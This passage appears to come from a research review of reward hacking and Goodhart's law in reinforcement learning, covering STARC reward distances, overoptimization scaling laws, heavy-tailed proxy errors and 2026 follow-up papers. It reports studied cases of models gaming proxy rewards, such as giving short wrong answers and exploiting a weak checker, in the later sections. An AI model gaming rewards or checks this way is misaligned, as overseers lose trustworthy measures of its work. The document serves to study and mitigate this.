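A STARC distance first replaces each reward with a standard representative of the rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between possible next states without changing the average. It then divides each representative by its size to remove differences in scale, and measures the distance between the two results. In the projected angle, the projection M gives the standard representative, and the division is unnecessary because an angle doesn't depend on length. A footnote in *STARC* allows an angle as the final measure.

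Every STARC distance d gives a bound on regret. If the proxy ranks π′ at least as high as π, then

J₀(π) − J₀(π′) ≤ U × (best true return − worst true return) × d(R₀, R₁)

where U is a constant for the environment. There is a matching lower bound with another constant, since for any two rewards some change of policy that the proxy doesn't oppose loses at least that much. Any other distance with both properties can differ from a STARC distance only by constant factors.

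Skalse and colleagues call this "essentially a complete answer" to the question of how to measure the distance between rewards. That is too strong, because the constants can be very large. In the 101-state example, optimising the proxy lost 99% of the range of true returns at an angle of 11 degrees. If 10,000 rare states shared the same 1% probability, the loss would be the same at about 1.1 degrees.

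Their experiments suggest that the distances are still informative in less contrived cases. In random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions, they compared 49,152 pairs of rewards and measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.856 for a STARC distance that uses ordinary straight-line length and 0.778 for EPIC, the earlier distance mentioned in the forum thread. Another STARC distance, which sums absolute differences, reached 0.873, so the geometry that makes the angle convenient for proofs may not give the best predictions.

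*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes a similar approach to errors in an agent's model of its environment. It first shows that any two non-trivial models that rank policies differently must reverse some ranking, just as rewards do. It then ignores reversals smaller than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than ε can occur if ε is above δ/(1 − γ)², where δ is the model's largest error in predicting the next state. For δ = 0.001, this limits reversals to about 0.1 when γ is 0.9, but only to about 10 when γ is 0.99.

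### What errors inverse reinforcement learning tolerates

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, which requires a model of how people's behaviour follows from what they want. The usual models assume that people act optimally or with a simple kind of noise, and nobody believes these assumptions are exactly right. Skalse and Abate began studying the consequences of such errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then measured the resulting errors in the inferred reward, using distances between rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a long article, combines these results with the work on ambiguity and STARC.

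Let f be the model that the learner assumes and g the process that actually produces the behaviour, each mapping a reward to a policy. The learner looks for a reward R₁ with f(R₁) = g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward. For f to be robust to g within ε, every such R₁ must lie within a distance ε of R₂. f must also be able to produce any policy that g produces, and the same distance bound must hold when f is correct.

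The usual models tolerate some errors, but Skalse and Abate find that even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Potential shaping shows how this can happen with the discount factor. A learner who assumes a discount factor of γ can't distinguish a reward R from R + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state), because the added terms don't affect behaviour at that discount factor. If the true discount factor is γ′, a term of (γ − γ′)Φ(next state) remains, and it does affect how the reward ranks policies. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, this term can outweigh R even if γ and γ′ are 0.98 and 0.99.

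This weakens one of Karwowski and colleagues' two suggestions for finding θ, which was to estimate it from the learning algorithm and the amount of data. The estimate would be valid only if the algorithm's assumptions about people were correct, and more data would not reveal an error in those assumptions.

### Whether low training error ensures low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), by Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang, Abate, Patrick Forré, Krueger and Skalse, asks whether a learned reward with a low average error on its data distribution is safe to optimise. It comes closest to the objection that Wentworth raised on the forum. Lang and Forré worked at the University of Amsterdam.

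For any fixed data distribution that covers every state and action, a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any error level fixed in advance, there are realistic data distributions under which a learned reward can meet that level and still lead to a policy with high regret. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist when training penalises the new policy for moving away from an old one, as is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

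In the snake example, suppose that 1% of the data concern snake farming and the rest are split between hunting and doing nothing. The bounty is correct except that it assigns farming a reward of 3 instead of −1. Its average error is only 0.04, on a scale where true rewards run from −1 to 1, yet optimising it leads everyone to farm snakes. An average error below 0.02 would have prevented this, because a learned reward must have at least that much error to rank farming above hunting. If farming made up only 0.1% of the data, the error would have to be below 0.002.

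The guarantee for full coverage follows from the 2ε argument. If every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction p of the data and the average error is ε, the error at any single pair is at most ε/p, so the regret is at most 2ε/(p(1 − γ)). This bound is not useful when there are many states, because p must then be tiny.

Fluri and colleagues make Wentworth's distinction between generalisation and approximation precise for learned rewards. Their negative result concerns the worst case, so it shows that a bad reward model can have a low error, not that training will produce one. Like the Goodhart paper, it assumes a fixed list of states and actions.

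### What the later work makes of the stopping rule

The two 2022 papers on hacking and ambiguity came out before "Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning", and the *STARC* preprint came out a few weeks before it, so most of the influence runs from these three papers to the later one. Karwowski and colleagues, all at Oxford except for the independent researcher Klaus Kiendlhofer, use a distance measure from *STARC* and cite the 2022 definition of reward hacking as related work.

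The long article by Skalse and Abate mentions the Goodhart paper twice, once in a list of nine works on the difficulty of writing rewards by hand and once in a clause that describes it as a study of misspecified rewards. Neither mention uses the stopping rule.

In a series of overviews posted in February 2025, Skalse judged the paper's explanation of Goodhart's law satisfactory and presented Theorem 1 as a model for how to optimise an imperfect reward. A designer would use facts such as the number of training samples to bound the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards, then use the theorem to determine which policy changes are safe. The overviews also list the amount of data that reward learning needs as an open problem, so there is not yet an established way to obtain this bound. The result of Fluri and colleagues suggests that the designer will need to know both the number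 of samples and how well they cover the behaviour that optimisation could produce.

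## Scaling laws for language models and what later papers cite the work for

The previous section covered theory about what could go wrong with a learned reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how performance declines when language models are pushed to score well on such a reward, and they called this decline overoptimization. The three worked at OpenAI and published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023, some months before Karwowski and colleagues posted theirs.

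### A reward model in place of people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and measuring overoptimization requires many such choices. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of collecting them by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of people. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used them to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

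They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the model itself never changes. Reinforcement learning does change the model. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy π₀ to a new policy π, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(response) / π₀(response))

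It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the new policy favours responses that the old one rarely gave. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000. For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues worked with its square root, d. They set the gold score to zero at the start and found that it followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

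reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β differ between the two methods and from proxy to proxy. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this means α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the score is α²/(4β). The score returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, α − β − β log d = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the score is β times d. The score returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Since KL is d squared, reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak, compared with 4 times for best-of-n.

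Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different ones, not by deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula still fitted. They acknowledge that the formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Larger proxies did better. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak, a modest fall in β makes the peak much later and higher. With α at 1, for instance, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raise it from 1.36 to 1.79.

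More data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to try to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted just like early stopping, since it never gave a higher gold score at the same KL, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. They also predicted, but did not measure, the effect of splitting a distance d into k rounds and training a new reward model on fresh feedback for each. If α and β stayed the same and the distances added up, the final gold score would rise by βd log k. This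 prediction supports the idea behind the algorithm in the Goodhart paper's appendix, which goes back to a better source whenever the proxy can no longer be trusted.

### Fitted curves and a mechanism

Karwowski and colleagues described the result of this work as a Goodhart curve. They set out to study many kinds of environment, not only language, and to explain the curve as well as record it.

The two papers seem to measure optimisation differently. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved (d), while Karwowski and colleagues varied the strength of a regulariser, such as a bonus for entropy (the policy's randomness). The measures are closely related, though, because a policy's entropy in any state is the log of the number of actions minus the KL divergence from the uniform policy. An entropy bonus is therefore a penalty on KL divergence, with a uniformly random agent as the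 starting point. The regulariser's strength determines how heavily KL divergence is penalised, and d reflects how much of it training produces. The larger difference is in the starting policy, because a language model already writes sensible text before reinforcement learning begins.

Best-of-n sampling also causes Goodharting in the three-action example. The agent draws n actions from the uniform policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In case A, where the designer prefers the second action, the expected true return is (2/3)^n − 2(1/3)^n. It rises from 0 at n = 1 to 0.22 at n = 2 and n = 3, then falls towards 0. The stopping rule works here too. For a θ of 35 degrees, its threshold is 1.27. The proxy gain per unit of distance is 1.98 from n = 1 to n = 2 but 1.22 from n = 2 to n = 3, so the rule stops at n = 2.

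Even so, neither paper's result follows from the other's. The geometric argument shows that the true return can start to fall where the path meets a face of the polytope, but it doesn't produce a term in d² or d log d. The fitted curves also can't hold indefinitely in a finite MDP, because they fall without limit, whereas a finite MDP has a worst policy. In the three-action example, d can never exceed 1.05.

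Gao and colleagues suggest that the gold score falls mainly because the proxy no longer tracks it on responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. Independent, normally distributed noise added to the true reward can't cause the fall. Optimising a proxy with such noise selects partly for the noise, but the true reward still rises by a fixed fraction of the proxy gain.

Neither paper establishes that a larger reward model, or one trained on more data, has a smaller projected angle θ from the true reward, so connecting their results this way would be an assumption. A direct test would measure θ for each of Gao and colleagues' proxies and check whether it predicts β better than the proxy's error on held-out comparisons does. The test needs this comparison because Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal error are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of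 data.

If a whole response counts as one action, cos θ is the ordinary correlation between the gold and proxy scores over every possible response to a prompt, all weighted equally. Nearly all possible responses are random strings of text, so θ would mainly measure how similarly the two models score meaningless text. A small MDP would be a better place to start, because researchers could train reward networks of several sizes on different numbers of comparisons, calculate θ exactly, and see whether the drop in true return shrinks as θ does.

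### Heavy tails and reference policies

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain the fall differently, by how extreme the proxy's errors can be. They treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed and true utility is not, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while being no more useful than that policy.

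Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² under the starting policy. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, for a KL of about 0.08. Raising the chance of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but for a KL of only about 0.00015. A KL penalty can hardly discourage a change with such a small KL. If the chance of exceeding x were e^(−x) instead, adding 10 in this way would require a KL of about 10, however large the error.

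Relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit if true utility is light-tailed and has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

Kwa and colleagues tested reward models by scoring random strings and ordinary model output, and by searching for inputs with unusually high rewards. The reward models looked mostly light-tailed. A policy that, 1% of the time, produced the best input they found would have a KL of over 13 but raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for the curves Gao and colleagues measured, although the tests covered different reward models. Goodharting doesn't require heavy tails either, since it occurs in the three-action example, where every reward is between −1.8 and 1.

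Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true utility in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption for two families of distributions. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for a very high proxy still selects for a very high goal. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to come with low values of the goal, so selecting for a very high proxy drives the goal to its minimum.

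In *Correlated Proxies*, presented at ICLR in 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some reference policy. In their account, reward hacking occurs when optimisation leads the agent to behaviour for which the correlation no longer holds. To prevent this, they penalise changes in the occupancy measure instead of changes in the probabilities of individual actions. The worst-case objective in the Goodhart paper also penalises part of the occupancy measure, but does not use a reference policy.

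The choice of reference policy changes which proxies look safe, so a designer would want to know both the angle between the two rewards and their correlation under that policy. In the 101-state example, the rewards are only 11 degrees apart because they agree in a hundred rare states, but their correlation under an agent that acts at random is −0.98, so the designer would see the problem immediately. In the snake bounty example, by contrast, the correlation is perfect until someone farms snakes, but the angle is 131 degrees.

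Correlation under the starting policy also helps predict the early part of a Gao-style curve. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(t × proxy reward), where t grows as the penalty shrinks. For small t, KL is about t² times half the variance of the proxy, and the gold score rises by about t times the covariance of the two rewards. If the gold scores have a variance of 1, the gold score therefore starts to rise by about √2 times the correlation for each unit of d, the square root of KL. The later fall depends on how the two rewards are related further from the starting policy.

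### What later papers use

Four 2026 papers by researchers outside the Oxford group cite the Goodhart paper as background. Some of them credit it with other people's results.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites the Goodhart paper together with Gao and colleagues for the claim that strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the proxy becomes unreliable. This is close to the explanation Gao and colleagues suggest, but it isn't the Goodhart paper's polytope mechanism. The proxies in that paper's experiments have no training data, and their error is the same at the start and end of optimisation.

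Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, credit both the paper and Skalse's 2022 work with showing that proxies are hackable "except under restrictive conditions", though this result comes from the 2022 theorem. Majka and El-Mhamdi discuss earlier attempts to formalise Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning, including those of Gao, Kwa and Skalse, but don't cite the Goodhart paper.

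The other two papers describe "Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" accurately, and both contain small examples to which its geometry applies. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes measurements of overoptimization "along the KL path" from those "in occupancy-measure geometry", and borrows Skalse's definition of a hackable pair. It studies training that adds up several rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Short answers are easier to produce than correct ones, so the model may learn to give short, wrong answers. In a test on the language model Qwen3-4B, adding the two rewards scored 0.220 for solving problems within four attempts, while a method that gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct scored 0.581.

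To analyse this, Li and colleagues use an MDP with one state and three actions. One action earns nothing, one mostly earns the easy reward, and one mostly earns the important reward. The summed rewards for these actions average 0, 1.1 and 1.01, while the true rewards average 0, 0.19 and 0.83. They find that the true return rises and then falls under several training methods.

This is because steepest ascent on the polytope from their starting policy first removes the useless action, which raises the true return from 0.38 to 0.62. It then runs along an edge towards the easy reward, and the true return drops to 0.19. The projected angle is about 52 degrees, but the stopping rule would halt at 0.62 for any θ between about 4 and 90 degrees, so even a large underestimate of the angle would not have changed where it stopped.

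In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) cite the paper for studying "the geometry of optimization". They consider automatic checkers that accept every correct answer but also some wrong ones. In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits, and the checker tested only the last two. After reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

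One of their simpler examples does not fit well with the claim that training roughly follows steepest ascent. It has one correct response, one wrong response that the checker accepts, and one response that the checker rejects. The proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Steepest ascent moves probability from the rejected response to the other two equally and then stops, so the true return never falls.

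Ordinary gradient training of a softmax policy, which stores one adjustable score per response, behaves differently. If the accepted error starts out more likely than the correct response, say at 10% versus 5%, both become more likely at first. Once few rejections remain, the error keeps gaining probability while the correct response loses it. This Goodharting involves no turn at a face and results from how the policy stores its probabilities. It lends some support to the forum commenter's warning about language-model training. The stopping rule still works because Theorem 1 doesn't depend on the path. With θ at its true value of 60 degrees, training would stop just as correctness began to fall.

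Moya and colleagues also prove that no record of training against such a checker can show which accepted answers are wrong, because two tasks with different correct answers can produce the same record. Cases A and B of the three-action example pose the same problem, and Karwowski and colleagues handle it by assuming a bound on θ. Moya and colleagues instead audit some of the accepted answers and use the results to correct training. In the digit task, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to reach 95.2% correctness.

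None of the four papers sets out to test the stopping rule or the worst-case objective. Li and colleagues change the reward, Moya and colleagues add information, and Meek and colleagues alter a model's internal activations while it runs. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for looking beyond early stopping of any kind because it caps the possible gain without distinguishing between reward the policy earned and reward it hacked. This criticism of the stopping rule is fair, as case B shows.

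The rule would also be useless for a language model if applied literally. Suppose again that a whole response counts as one action. Training only moves probability among responses the model might plausibly give. Suppose these make up one in a trillion of all possible strings, which is probably a large overestimate, and that their proxy scores vary about as much as those of strings in general. Any change in the policy would then be within a ten-thousandth of a degree of perpendicular to the proxy. The rule would stop training at the first step unless the designer could guarantee that θ was smaller than that gap.

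The 101-state example has the same defect on a small scale. One way to avoid it would be to weight each response by its probability under the starting policy, much as Laidlaw and colleagues judge a proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. The proof of Theorem 1 would still hold, because it uses only lengths and angles. But the designer would then need a bound on a different angle, which would give very little weight to anything the starting policy rarely does, including the snake farms.
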